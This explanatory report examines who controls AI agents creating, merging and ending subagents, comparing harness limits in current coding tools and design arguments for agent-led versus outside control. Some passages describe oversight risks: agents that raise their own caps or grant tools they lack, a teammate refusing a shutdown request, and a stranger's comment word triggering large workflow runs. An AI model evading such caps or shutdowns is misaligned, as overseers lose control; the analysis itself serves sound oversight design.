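# Who should decide when AI agents create, merge or end other agents

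## What are structural decisions, and who could make them?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It receives a task, calls a tool such as a web search or a file editor, processes the result, and acts again until it finishes or something stops it. Many AI systems now consist of several agents, and in some of them one agent can create, merge or end others. These choices are structural decisions, as are changes to which agents work together. The builders of a system can leave structural decisions to the agents themselves, to an agent in charge, to fixed rules in the surrounding software, or to people. Who sets limits on these decisions is a separate question from who makes them.

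The idea of many programs working together is older than language models. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, trace it to a research field whose agents followed explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans. The behaviour of today's agents comes from what a model learned in training and from the text it receives. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, sorted the newer systems by structure into groups of equals, leaders with followers, nested mixtures of the two, and "dynamic" systems, where the number of agents and their roles can change during the work. The designer of a fixed system chooses its structure before it runs, but someone or something has to keep making those choices while a dynamic system is running.

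### The parts of an agent

The language model at the centre reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. Everything the model considers at a given moment must fit in its context window, a limited span of text that holds the instructions, the task, the earlier steps and the results of tool calls. Bădică and colleagues treat the window as the agent's short-term memory. Material outside it doesn't affect the model's next step unless a tool fetches it.

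Ordinary software, called the harness, does the rest. It offers the model a list of tools, carries out the calls that the model writes, puts the results into the context window and runs the model again. It can also refuse a call or stop the loop. So when an agent "creates another agent", the model writes a request and the harness carries it out. Much of the later discussion about limits depends on this division of work.

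A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task, usually with its own context window. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, distinguishes agents from tools by whether they have private memory that persists from one turn to the next. By this test, a critic program that keeps running notes is an agent, but it would be a tool if it were started afresh for each question. Without some such distinction, every call to a model would count as a separate agent.

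### Why anyone splits the work

Limited context is the usual reason to create another agent. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that in long sessions, every file an agent reads and every tangent it follows stays in its context window, which slows responses and raises costs. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* gives the example of a customer-support agent that must look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history can add more than 2,000 tokens, nearly all useless for the diagnosis. If a second agent reads the history and returns a summary, the first receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs.

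Agents can also work in parallel, so a set of independent subtasks takes only as long as the slowest one. But Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models) warns that systems of several agents often take longer overall than a single agent, because they do much more computation. It says the main benefit is thoroughness, because several agents can search more material than one context window could hold.

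Another reason to use separate agents is specialisation. An agent with twenty or more tools often struggles to pick the right one, and some jobs call for conflicting instructions, such as being patient with an upset customer and strict about a colleague's code. Separate agents can have their own instructions and permissions. For example, a reviewing agent can be limited to reading files so that it cannot damage them.

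In Anthropic's own testing, systems of several agents typically used three to ten times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because the agents duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise results for one another. The company also reports that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs, only to find that better instructions for a single agent worked just as well. Deciding whether to create another agent therefore means weighing its likely benefits against the extra tokens and design work.

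### Twenty laws, four subagents

Suppose a person asks an agent to compare twenty countries' data-protection laws on the deadline for reporting a leak. Each law is 30,000 tokens long, so the agent can't fit all 600,000 tokens into its 200,000-token context window at once. It could read the laws one by one and keep notes, but it decides instead to split them into four groups of five and give each group to a subagent. It is now an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task, starts subagents and combines their results.

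To start a subagent, the orchestrator calls a tool and writes a prompt. In Anthropic's software, as *Subagents in the SDK* describes, the harness then opens a new conversation with its own instructions and tools. The prompt is the only content the orchestrator passes to the subagent, which does not see the earlier conversation unless the orchestrator chooses to copy all of it across. If the person said at the start that weekends do not count towards the deadline, and the orchestrator leaves this out of the prompt, four subagents will start work without that information.

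The four agents run in parallel, each with 150,000 tokens of law in its context window. They search, read, look up definitions and discard false leads, but each sends only its final report to the orchestrator. At 1,500 tokens per report, the orchestrator reads 6,000 tokens instead of 600,000 and writes its comparison from the reports.

The drawback of this saving is that the orchestrator can miss problems in a subagent's work. If one subagent could not find the official text of a law and relied on a newspaper summary, the orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent reports it. If the subagent does, the orchestrator has another structural decision to make. It can start a fifth subagent, send the same one back, or check the law itself. Once it has what it needs, it ends the subagents and delivers the comparison. In the simplest designs, it doesn't have to order the subagents to end, because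 each one stops when it returns its result.

OpenAI's example for its own developer service is a smaller job with the same structure. An agent gives each of two software releases to a separate subagent, waits for both results and combines them into one summary.

### Spawn, merge, terminate, topology

To spawn an agent is to create it while the system is running. To terminate an agent is to end it, whether or not it has finished its task. Termination does not always erase the agent. In Anthropic's software, the record of a subagent's work can outlast the subagent, and a later request can resume most kinds of subagent with their full history. To merge agents is to replace two or more of them with one that takes over their work and what they have learned. If two of the four subagents turned out to be reading laws that implement the same European regulation, the orchestrator might replace them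 with one agent that holds the findings of both. Merging agents differs from combining their reports, which leaves the same agents in place.

Topology means which agents exist and which of them exchange work or messages. In the case of the twenty laws, the topology is a star, with the orchestrator in the middle and no contact between the subagents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes alternatives, including a shared store that every agent reads and writes directly. With such a store, the subagent reading French law could use a definition that the one reading Belgian law had just noted down.

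Akhbari's vocabulary gives structural decisions a formal place of their own. At each step *t* of a run, some agent *a* takes an action *u*, and every possible action falls into one of four classes:

$$u_t \in \alpha_t(a_t) \,\cup\, \mathrm{SEND}_t \,\cup\, \Pi_{\mathrm{meta}} \,\cup\, \{\mathrm{HALT}\}$$

The first class, α, contains the tools that the acting agent may use at that moment. SEND contains messages to other agents, and HALT ends the whole run. The remaining class, Π_meta, contains the structural actions. SPAWN adds an agent and KILL retires one. GRANT gives an agent a tool and REVOKE takes one away. FORK splits the work into independent branches, JOIN brings them back together, and CONSOLIDATE stores the result of a run for later runs.

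No single action on the list merges two agents. JOIN combines branches of work, and CONSOLIDATE writes to a store. One could still merge two agents by saving what both have learned, retiring them, and spawning a successor that starts from the saved material. Engram, one of the research systems that Akhbari analyses, already does this with one agent at a time. It condenses a spent agent's findings, discards the agent's context and starts a fresh agent.

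The separation lets a designer ask whether one more agent is worth adding, since a structural action itself uses computation, for example to fill a new context window. It also shows that a single SPAWN changes the set of agents, the assignment of tools and the lines of communication.

Akhbari also distinguishes the connections between agents from the choice of which connection to use next. A topology diagram shows only the connections. Agents connected in the same way can run under one central router, several nested routers, or none. Whoever chooses which connection to use may have no power to add or remove agents, so a star-shaped diagram is little evidence of who makes the structural decisions.

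### Who could decide

There are five candidates, and real systems mix them.

- The working agent. A subagent finds that one of its five laws has eight hundred pages of annexes and starts a helper. Its choice depends on how well it judges its own chances, and so on its calibration: the match between how likely an agent says success is and how often it succeeds.
- An orchestrator. It sees the whole task and the reports, though not the work behind them. It may do some of the work itself, in which case it is also a working agent.
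- A supervisor, meaning an agent or program that stays out of the task and only sets up, changes or ends the team that does it. The name alone proves little. In Glia, another system in Akhbari's survey, the agent called Supervisor has no tools and can only question and redirect a second agent. It creates and ends nobody, so it is an adviser and not a supervisor in this sense.
- A rule or a trained program outside the agents. The rule might be as plain as "one subagent for every five documents", or the program might predict from the task how large a team it needs. AIRA₂, a system for machine-learning research, uses a rule of the first sort: a sampling procedure chooses an earlier solution for each new worker to improve, and the worker submits one candidate and ends.
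- A person. The order can come before the work starts, in words such as "spawn two agents" or "use one agent per point", which OpenAI's *Subagents* gives as examples, or while the agents are running.

An outside mechanism is anything that makes or limits structural decisions and that the working agents cannot change. A rule can be an outside mechanism, but not if it is kept in a file that the agents are free to edit.

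### Proposing, deciding, enforcing, setting limits

"Control" of the agents covers at least four powers: proposing a change, deciding on it, enforcing limits and setting them. In the example of the subagent with the eight hundred pages of annexes, the subagent proposes a change by telling the orchestrator that it needs a helper, and the orchestrator decides by agreeing. The harness counts five running agents, the maximum allowed, and enforces that limit by refusing the request. The person who configured the system set the limit.

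These powers can be split among four parties or all held by one. Anthropic's documentation divides them roughly so that the model decides when to spawn subagents and how many, the developer may set limits on depth, number and spending, and the software enforces those limits. Asking the model in the prompt to delegate less influences its decision but doesn't enforce a limit.

Such systems often have two kinds of limit. A hard limit is a ceiling on tokens, money, time, number of agents or depth (how many generations of subagents can descend from the first agent), and the harness enforces it without evaluating the work. A lifetime limit is a fixed span of time, tasks or tokens after which an agent or team ends, whatever its results.

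Choosing a structure and setting limits on it are separate decisions, and arguments about the subject often go wrong by treating them as one. "Let the agents organise themselves" may mean that agents choose freely within limits they cannot change, or that they have no limits. Human control can be just as ambiguous, since a person may pick four subagents by hand but put no limit on what those four then start. The power to set limits deserves particular attention because an agent that can raise its own limit has no limit in practice, even if the harness always enforces the current number.

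### Why the question matters for safety

Whoever can create agents can multiply what agents do. Spending is the clearest example, because each agent makes its own paid calls to the model, and a subagent that can create agents may start subagents of its own. If every agent starts four others for three generations, one request produces 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 subagents, even if nobody intended that number. The number of agents can also keep growing with no natural stopping point.

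Creating more agents also multiplies the actions they can take. Eighty-four agents with permission to send e-mail or delete files can do so in eighty-four places at once, and a person who could follow one agent's work step by step cannot follow all of theirs. An agent that creates a subagent also assigns its tools, and if it can assign a tool that it lacks itself, it could get around its own restrictions.

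Mistakes also pass from the orchestrator to its subagents. The forgotten remark about weekends would distort all four reports on the twenty laws in the same way, and their agreement would look like confirmation. The orchestrator may also lose information if it ends a subagent before the subagent has reported its findings, such as that the text of one law was not the official version.

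## Who makes these decisions in today's systems?

In most current products that can create agents, the language model doing the work decides when to create one, and the harness limits how many agents can run or how deeply they can nest. The best evidence comes from coding agents, which write and test software, because many of their developers publish the source code. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the code of 13 such agents and found that in five of them the main agent can create others.

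The figure of five in thirteen is not an estimate of how common spawning is, because Rombaut chose well-known agents without attempting a complete list, left out platforms built mainly to coordinate several agents, and excluded closed-source products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Rombaut also ran no performance tests, so the study can show how developers have divided the power to delegate but not which division produces better work.

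### Five open-source designs

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, gives the model the fullest set of controls. The model can use five tools to spawn an agent, send it more input, wait for its result, close it and resume it, but none of them merges two agents. The model chooses when to delegate and what to hand over. An agent at the maximum depth loses the five tools, so it cannot create agents of its own.

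OpenCode has one delegation tool and a fixed set of roles, including one for planning and one for exploring code. The model picks the role, but the harness determines what each role may do. For example, the planning agent cannot use the file-editing tools on most paths. However, it can still run shell commands, so it can change those files anyway unless something also restricts the shell.

In OpenHands, a parent controller delegates by creating a child controller and forwarding events to it. The system records the delegation in the same log as all other events. The log stays intact even when the system shortens an agent's context, so a person can replay the session afterwards and find out which agent created which. The log helps with an investigation, but it doesn't give the person a say in the delegation when it happens.

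Cline, which runs inside a code editor, has two simpler tools, one for starting a new task and one for using subagents. Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, gives each subagent its own turn limit and deadline. When the deadline passes, the subagent gets one last turn to produce a result, so unreported findings are less likely to be lost.

Rombaut takes these mechanisms as evidence of different assumptions about who should control delegation. But in all five systems, the model decides whether to delegate while it works. The systems differ mainly in the kinds of agent the model can choose from, the record that remains and the limits on what it creates.

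The harness also starts some agents without a request from the model. When a conversation in OpenCode grows too long, the harness cuts old tool outputs, then calls a dedicated agent to summarise the rest. Codex CLI runs a background process that extracts notes from past sessions and starts a subagent to consolidate them. In both cases the developers decided in advance when an extra agent is worth having.

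In the eight systems without spawning, developers made nearly all these decisions in advance. Prometheus passes work between the parts of a graph that its developers wrote. Agentless has no agent loop. It generates several candidate patches independently and picks one by majority vote.

### Codex CLI and the person's request

According to documentation from the spring of 2026, OpenAI allows six agent threads open at once by default and one level of nesting, so the main agent can start subagents but they cannot start their own. In batch jobs that divide a data file among many workers, an optional setting limits how long each worker runs. Developers can also define roles for subagents and describe each one, and the model uses the descriptions to choose a role.

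Users can change the caps in their own configuration file. A software project can also include a configuration file that overrides the user's. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads the project's file only if the user trusts the project. OpenAI's example of a code-review team sets both caps in a project file. A user who trusts a project may therefore be accepting caps that someone else chose.

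A model with tools for spawning agents may still need a user's request before using them. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog, describes an "explicit-request-only" mode in which Codex spawns subagents only if the user's prompt asks for delegation. Instructions stored in the project don't count as such a request. In "proactive" mode, Codex may also delegate without being asked, for example when a task matches the description of a user-defined subagent. The caps on threads and depth apply in both modes.

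Vaughan describes explicit-request-only as the name for what Codex already did by default before version 0.142. If that is right, a person proposed the delegation and the model worked out the details. The "full control" Rombaut attributes to the model would then describe the tools it has but overstate how free it usually is to use them.

### Subagents and teams in Claude Code

Claude Code offers subagents, agent teams and workflows, and each divides these decisions differently. For ordinary subagents, Claude decides whether to delegate by comparing the task with a short description of each type of subagent. A user can encourage delegation by writing "use proactively" in a description, or direct Claude to run a particular subagent by typing its name after an @ sign. Even then, Claude writes the instructions the subagent receives.

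According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the default limits are 20 subagents running at once and three layers of nesting below the main conversation. Users can change both limits through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system it runs on. There is no limit on the total number of subagents over a session. When 20 are running, a request for another fails with an error message telling Claude not to retry. However, a resumed subagent takes up a place without being checked against the limit, so more than 20 can run at once.

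Claude can stop a subagent and later resume it by sending it a message. But if a person stopped the subagent, the harness blocks Claude's message and reports the cancellation, and Claude can't resume the subagent until the person does. A person's decision to stop a subagent therefore overrides Claude's decision to resume it.

Agent teams give the agents more independence. One session leads, and its teammates have their own context windows, message each other directly and can claim tasks from a shared list. The feature is experimental and off by default, but once a user turns it on, Claude chooses the number of teammates and launches them without asking for confirmation. Claude can also form a team by accident, because it may name an ordinary subagent in order to message it later, and naming a subagent turns it into a teammate.

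Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends starting with three to five teammates but sets no hard limit. Only the lead can add teammates, and leadership cannot pass to another agent. When the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate can refuse and explain why, but a person can stop it directly.

In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate that starts in planning mode must send its plan to the lead before it changes any files. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead or any other agent reviewing it. The usual permission checks still apply to the teammate's later edits and commands.

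### Workflows: the model writes the rule

In a workflow, Claude writes a short program that starts the agents, and the harness runs it. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives an example of a workflow that checks a website's code for missing login checks. The program asks one agent to list the relevant files and then starts one agent per file, so a list of 300 files leads to 301 agents in total. Claude wrote the rule of one agent per file, but neither Claude nor the user has to know the number of agents beforehand.

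Once the program is running, it determines what happens next, and Claude no longer chooses each agent turn by turn. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* describes such a program as a custom harness that Claude writes for the job. The agents it starts do not control the program, but a model wrote it, so it can be as badly judged as any other decision the model makes. The limits that do not depend on Claude are in the software that executes the program. By default, that software allows 16 agents at once, and users can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 256. It also allows 1,000 agents per run, to prevent runaway loops, and Anthropic documents no setting for changing that limit.

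Anthropic also gives Claude a target size, by default fewer than ten agents, or fewer than five on its Pro subscription. The target is advisory, and a prompt that calls for more agents overrides it. If a run schedules more than 25 agents or is on track to use more than 1.5 million tokens, the user sees a warning, but the run continues.

How much say a person has depends on the permission mode. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a confirmation the first time a workflow starts. In manual mode, the user sees the planned phases and can read the program before every run, unless they have waived this for a saved workflow. In auto mode, the user confirms only the first launch, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, there is no prompt. A workflow takes no instructions from the user while it runs, so a person who wants to approve each stage has to run the stages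 as separate workflows.

When a setting called ultracode is on, Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task without waiting for a request. The large-run warning no longer appears, auto mode skips even the first confirmation, and the cap of 20 on ordinary subagents no longer applies. An administrator can remove ultracode only by disabling workflows for the whole organisation.

Until Anthropic changed the software in version 2.1.210, a workflow could start without a person proposing it. The word "ultracode" could trigger one from a comment on a proposed code change or an automated message from another program, so a stranger's comment could in principle have set off a large run. The word now counts only in a prompt that the user types.

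### How many agents, in practice

Anthropic describes ordinary subagents as suited to a few delegated tasks per turn, teams to a handful of long-running peers, and workflows to dozens or hundreds of agents per run. One of its examples for workflows is a change to 500 files. These figures describe what Anthropic designed each arrangement for, not what customers run. The warning at 25 agents suggests that Anthropic still regards a run of that size as unusual in an ordinary session.

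Some evidence suggests that few developers customise these features. Rombaut cites Galster and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 2,926 code repositories and found that subagent configurations were rare. This is weak evidence of how often agents create other agents, since Claude Code's built-in subagents need no configuration.

Whether a cap applies to each agent or to the whole session matters as much as its size. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, allows five levels of nesting and five active children per agent by default, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*. Taken alone, these two limits would permit 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents at once. OpenClaw also limits concurrent child runs to eight by default, but this doesn't lower the total because the limit applies to each spawning session separately. Claude Code's cap of 20 covers the whole session,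 so deeper nesting doesn't raise it.

### The usual division of powers

The table lists default limits. A dash marks a point that Rombaut's comparison of delegation leaves open.

| System | Who proposes | Who decides | What is capped | Who can change the cap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Codex CLI | The person, or the model in proactive mode | The model | 6 open threads; 1 level | The user; a trusted project's file |
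| OpenCode | The model | The model, from set roles | Each role's tools | – |
| OpenHands | The model | The model | – | – |
| Cline | The model | The model | – | – |
| Gemini CLI | The model | The model | Turns and time per subagent | – |
| Claude Code subagents | The person or the model | The model | 20 at once; 3 levels; no total | The user |
| Claude Code teams | The person or the model | The lead agent | No cap on number; only the lead adds teammates | No setting for the rule on who adds them |
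| Claude Code workflows | The person, or the model with ultracode | The model writes the program; the person may have to approve it | 16 at once; 1,000 per run | The user for the first; no documented setting for the second |
| OpenClaw | The agent | The agent | 5 levels; 5 active children and 8 concurrent runs per agent | Whoever configures it, up to 5 levels and 20 children |

Usually, as in Anthropic's software, the model decides within limits that people set and the harness enforces. People can make the first proposal or approve a plan, but few of these products ask them about each new agent. As long as the model stays within the caps, hardly anything else affects which agents it creates, apart from the roles in OpenCode and the programs in workflows.

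The table lists no supervisor that stays out of the task. The lead of a Claude Code team comes closest. It is an orchestrator whose teammates are unusually independent, but Anthropic warns that it sometimes starts doing the tasks itself instead of waiting for them.

Most of the caps limit the number of agents or levels, and only workflows have a documented limit on the total number of agents created. In the other systems that cap simultaneous agents, a model can keep replacing finished agents with new ones for as long as the session and the user's budget last.

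The person who can raise a cap is often the person whose task has reached it. That is reasonable for a developer working alone, since they also pay the bill. In an organisation, an employee in a hurry may raise the limit unless an administrator has locked it. Users who never open the settings get the vendor's default, which is one level of nesting in Codex CLI, three in Claude Code and five in OpenClaw.

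## What are the arguments for and against letting agents decide?

In most current products, the model decides when to create agents and people cap how many it can run. Two designers of such systems would change this division in opposite directions. Lu (2025), in *IACT*, argues that the working agents should choose the structure as they go. Ou (2026), in *Multi-agent Topology Dynamic Management Plan*, argues that decisions about structure should be made outside the agents. Neither reports an experiment comparing the two arrangements. Each argument has several premises, which are numbered because evidence against one may not affect the others.

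### The case for the agents

In the Interactive Agents Call Tree (IACT), the design behind an assistant called kragent.ai, a model decides which agents to create, when to call them, what to tell them, and when to go back to the agent above it with a question. Lu's reason is that "intelligence cannot be explicitly scheduled". A developer who plans the workflow in advance has to assume how complex the solution will be, but in open-ended work that becomes clear only as the work proceeds.

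Lu's example is a coding agent that meets an unfamiliar library halfway through writing a program. It creates a research agent to find the documentation and some examples, then carries on. To plan for this, a developer would have had to know which libraries would come up and which of them the model didn't know. The argument has four premises:

- A1. Some of a task's needs appear only during the work.
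- A2. The working agent notices those needs before anyone else does.
- A3. A structure fixed in advance fails when the task departs from the plan.
- A4. The working agent can judge whether another agent would meet the need, and it acts on that judgement.

Lu argues for the first three but assumes A4. The argument fails without A4, because an agent that notices a gap but responds badly is no better than a fixed plan.

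The white paper offers qualitative evidence instead of benchmarks, mainly two work records from early 2024. In one, a user asks the system to find an image-generating model, test it and turn it into a small web service. In the other, the system downloads Richard Feynman's lectures, transcribes them and answers a physics question from the transcript. Lu's written accounts of both cases don't mention one agent creating another, so they provide little evidence about the merits of doing so. In the second case, the agent also skipped every video in a certain file format, and the user noticed the omission. A need appeared during the work, as A1 predicts, but the working agent missed it, contrary to A2.

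Other observations in the white paper count against A2 and A4. The surrounding software, not the agent, tracks how full the context window is and warns the agent when it is nearly full. When models lack information, they tend to guess and carry on instead of asking the agent above them. For example, an agent that guesses what a library does will not create a researcher to find out. Lu treats this as a weakness of current models that further training might correct.

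Even if A1 to A3 are all true, they show only that structural decisions have to be made while the system is running. An orchestrator or an outside program could make them. In another pattern that Lu describes, a coding agent without internet access asks its parent for help, and the parent creates the research agent. Here the working agent proposes and the parent decides. Lu also decided in advance that the agents always form a tree, because loops are hard to keep consistent and a simple chain can't divide work into parallel parts.

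### The case for deciding from outside

Ou's note summarises a discussion with Claude, Anthropic's model, about who should create, merge and end agents. Ou concludes that an agent's own confidence is an unreliable basis for these decisions, and proposes an outside mechanism that gives every structure a limited life. The case has five premises:

- O1. Agents are overconfident.
- O2. An agent's earlier steps bias its later choices.
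- O3. Agents do not notice their own overload. By the time an agent recognises that it needs to expand, it is often expanding already.
- O4. Nobody can predict which structure will work. One can only find out afterwards that a structure has failed.
- O5. Replacing a structure is better than altering it while it runs.

The twenty-laws example illustrates O2. Once the orchestrator has divided the laws among four subagents, its context window fills with its own plan and reports that follow it. The orchestrator will then probably keep the same division, even if another would now be better.

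Ou rejected one of Claude's suggestions because of O4. The suggestion was to look for early signs of trouble in the pattern of messages between agents. Such signs are useful only to someone who already knows which patterns lead to good work, and Ou believes nobody knows this.

Ou's note is a design proposal and gives no measurements for any of the five premises. It also leaves open how long a structure should last and whether to measure that in time, tasks or tokens.

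### Rebuilding instead of restructuring

O5 comes from immutable infrastructure, a practice in which engineers replace a running server instead of repairing or reconfiguring it. They start a new server with the change built in and switch off the old one. In Ou's version for agents, the mechanism saves a specification of the job, ends the whole team and builds a new team from it. Ou argues that forced merges or splits disrupt agents that have settled into a way of working, and that settling again takes a lot of resources.

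Suppose the four subagents are halfway through the twenty laws when it turns out that five of the laws, spread across all four groups, implement the same European regulation. One agent should read those five together. Restructuring would mean moving laws between running agents whose notes assume the old division. Rebuilding would end all four and pass their finished findings and the remaining laws to a new team. If each subagent was partway through a 30,000-token law, the new team would reread at most 120,000 tokens. The new team would also lack any information left out of the specification, such as the person's remark about weekends or a doubt that a subagent had not yet reported.

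Lu made the opposite choice in IACT, where the tree of agents remains after the task is finished, so a user who wants the second chapter revised can return to the agent that wrote it. Rebuilding an agent discards everything it has accumulated in its context, including both sound information and wrong assumptions. Whether O5 holds therefore depends on how often agents go wrong in ways that rebuilding them would fix.

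O5 also leaves open who should decide, because an orchestrator could follow the same policy by ending its subagents and starting new ones, without any outside mechanism.

### What an outside observer misses

Ou also records Claude's objection that outside observers have biases of their own, because they usually decide on the basis of aggregate figures. Rare but important signals barely show up in such figures, which also leave out the meaning of what an agent has found. The objection draws on *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book by the political scientist James C. Scott about why large state plans fail. It implies that complete outside control of agents makes a system controllable but impoverished.

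*The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), Scott's summary of the book, gives the example of forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there reduced each forest to a single number, its yearly timber revenue, which left out fodder, fruit, medicines and most of the plants and animals. Foresters then planted new forests to suit this measure, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. These gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century. But they were more vulnerable to storms and disease, and they declined steeply once they had exhausted the soil that the old forests had built up.

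For a team of agents, the equivalent of timber revenue would be tokens used, time taken and tasks completed. All three could look normal in the twenty-laws example even though one subagent had relied on a newspaper summary instead of the law itself. This gives the case for the agents a further premise:

- A5. Outside observers see totals and miss rare but important signals.

Scott also shows that measuring something can change it. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, so peasants built houses with as few as possible, and their health suffered for over a century. A cap on the number of agents could have a similar side effect if an orchestrator stays under it by giving each subagent too much to read.

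But local knowledge has limits too. Scott describes how residents of several Connecticut towns each call their own town's road to Durham "the Durham Road". Residents know which road is meant, but an ambulance dispatcher needs the state's route number. In a reply also published in Cato Unbound (2010), the economist Brad DeLong added that a state that cannot see into society cannot protect people from local abuses. Similarly, a mechanism that only counts tokens will not detect a subagent misusing its permission to send e-mail.

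The comparison with states is imperfect, because a harness can record everything its agents read and write. An outside observer can therefore get the details, but there may be too much to read. Another model could read all 600,000 tokens of law along with the subagents' notes, but this would cancel much of the saving from dividing the work.

A5 is also a weaker objection to limits than to outside choice, because the harness needs only a count to enforce a spending limit. A program that chooses the structure needs a measure of whether the work is going well, and totals can be misleading about that.

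Ou's compromise is that outside signals should be the main basis for decisions and inside signals should supplement them, but it is unclear how this would work. Ou's plan has hard limits, lifetime limits and an optional record of past results, none of which gives an agent's report a defined role while the team is running. If a subagent reports that it needs another hour to check a suspicious text just as its lifetime ends, it is still ended under the plan as written.

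### Does overconfidence call for outside choice?

An agent that overrates its own ability will try to do too much alone and create too few helpers, while one that overrates its plan may create too many. O1 therefore doesn't imply Ou's expectation that overconfident agents will expand blindly. A cap can stop an agent from creating too many helpers, but not too few. If it creates too few, something outside the agent has to start a helper or prompt the agent to do so, much as IACT's software warns an agent whose context window is nearly full.

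Economists have a well-developed theory that applies to an agent that wants too many helpers. It concerns a person who must rely on a better-informed but biased expert, such as a manager who knows local conditions but also wants a larger division. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) describes a cap as a middle way between taking the decision from the expert and leaving it entirely to them. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses a standard model to compare several ways of drawing on the expert's knowledge.

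The model is easy to restate for subagents. Suppose a job needs between 0 and 20 of them, with every number equally likely. Only the working agent knows how many, and it always wants *b* more than the job needs. The loss is the average squared difference between the number needed and the number created. If an outsider allows 10 every time, the loss is 20²/12, or about 33.3. If the agent chooses freely, the loss is *b*². The best cap is 20 − *b*, and for any *b* up to 10 it gives a loss of

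$$b^2 - \frac{b^3}{15}$$

| Extra subagents the agent wants | Outsider always allows 10 | Agent reports, outsider decides | Agent chooses freely | Agent chooses up to the best cap |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 2 | 33.3 | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 (cap of 18) |
| 6 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 36.0 | 21.6 (cap of 14) |
| 10 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 33.3 (cap of 10) |

If the agent wants only two extra, its knowledge helps far more than its bias hurts, and a cap adds little. If it wants six extra, letting it choose freely is slightly worse than fixing the number, but letting it choose under a cap is better than either. If it wants ten extra, it would hit the best cap on every job, so letting it choose has no benefit. Jain and Roy conclude that a cap works well when the conflict is small, but that the person in charge should take the choice away when the conflict is large. In this model, overconfidence is enough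 to justify a cap, but someone else should choose the number only when the overconfidence is severe.

The column in which the agent only reports is relevant to Ou's compromise. An agent that wants two more subagents than the job needs has a reason to exaggerate, and an outsider who knows this will discount its report. In the best case, the outsider can trust the agent only on whether the job needs more than six subagents. The outsider then allows 13 if it does and 3 if it doesn't, which is much worse than letting the agent choose under a cap.

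However, the expert in this model knows the truth but wants something else, whereas an overconfident agent is mistaken about the truth. If the agent honestly asks for two too many every time, an outsider can subtract two and always get the right number, which no cap on the agent's choices can achieve. If the agent's errors vary at random, its requests and choices carry little information, and a fixed number may be best.

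It therefore matters both how overconfident an agent is on average and whether it is still more confident about tasks it can do than about tasks it can't. Suppose an agent gives itself a 95% chance of success on easy tasks, which it always completes, and 75% on hard ones, which it completes half the time. It is overconfident about the hard tasks, but an outsider could still use its estimates to decide which tasks need help.

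Jia shows that a single cap is not always the best limit. Suppose jobs need either 8 or 18 subagents and the agent always wants two more than the job needs. Under a cap of 18, small jobs get 10. If the outsider instead lets the agent choose only 8 or 18, it picks the right number for both kinds of job. For a small job it wants 10, and 8 is closer to 10 than 18 is.

*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) explains that the person in charge of several decisions can also allow more freedom on one in exchange for restraint on another. For example, an agent might be free to create more subagents if each uses fewer tokens. In both arrangements, the person in charge restricts the options and the agent uses its knowledge to choose among them.

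Experiments with language models offer some support for such mixtures. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) found that agents working in a fixed order but choosing their own roles did better than both centrally directed and fully autonomous teams. However, these agents did not create other agents.

### If nobody can predict which structure will work

O4 applies to outside designers as much as to agents. If nobody can predict whether four subagents will do better than five, that includes a person, a trained program or a supervising model. So the premise gives no reason to prefer outsiders' choices to the agents' own, but it does give a reason to make structures easy to try and easy to end, whoever chooses them.

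Ou's hard limits and lifetime limits are consistent with this, since both apply to good and bad structures alike. The difficulty comes when a structure's lifetime ends and something has to choose the next one. Ou suggests recording each task, the structure used and the result, then favouring structures that have cost less in the past. Some randomness would remain so the system doesn't settle permanently on one structure. But if past results can guide the choice, structures are partly predictable after all.

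A weaker version of O4 avoids the contradiction. Perhaps nobody can predict how a structure will do on a single task, but records can show which structures do better over many similar tasks. Whoever has the records then has the advantage. That will usually be something outside the team, since a new subagent has only the information its prompt and tools provide. But the harness could give the records to the orchestrator, so this version doesn't settle who should choose either.

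Learning from records requires many similar tasks, a reliable measure of success and failures that do little harm. A firm that compares laws every week could try out different teams, but someone who needs a single comparison could not. If an agent deletes the wrong files, rebuilding the team doesn't restore them. The objection in A5 also applies to the measure of success. A team that quickly accepted the newspaper summary would have a better record of costs and completed tasks than one that used tokens looking for the official text.

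O4 also seems to weaken A4, because an agent that creates a helper is predicting that the helper will be useful. But the coding agent only has to predict that documentation would help with an unfamiliar library, not whether five agents would be better than one for the whole program. Agents might be good at such narrow predictions even if nobody can predict the best overall structure. If so, it would make sense to let a working agent ask for a particular helper while something else determined the team's size and structure.

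Setting limits takes less foresight than choosing structures. To set a spending limit, a person only has to know what they can afford. Even a limit meant to match the needs of the work can be set with very little information. Jia considers someone who knows the average need and the expert's bias, but not how the need varies from case to case. If the average need is greater than the bias, that person's best protection against the worst case is to draw a cap at random, announce it and let the expert choose freely below it.

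## How well do models organise other agents when they are allowed to?

Models that can create subagents usually do better on broad searches and large reading jobs than the same models working alone. They are less reliable at judging when to create subagents, how many to create and how to interpret their reports. The case for letting agents decide depends on these judgements. In the best-documented systems, people first had to improve the models' judgement through written instructions or training.

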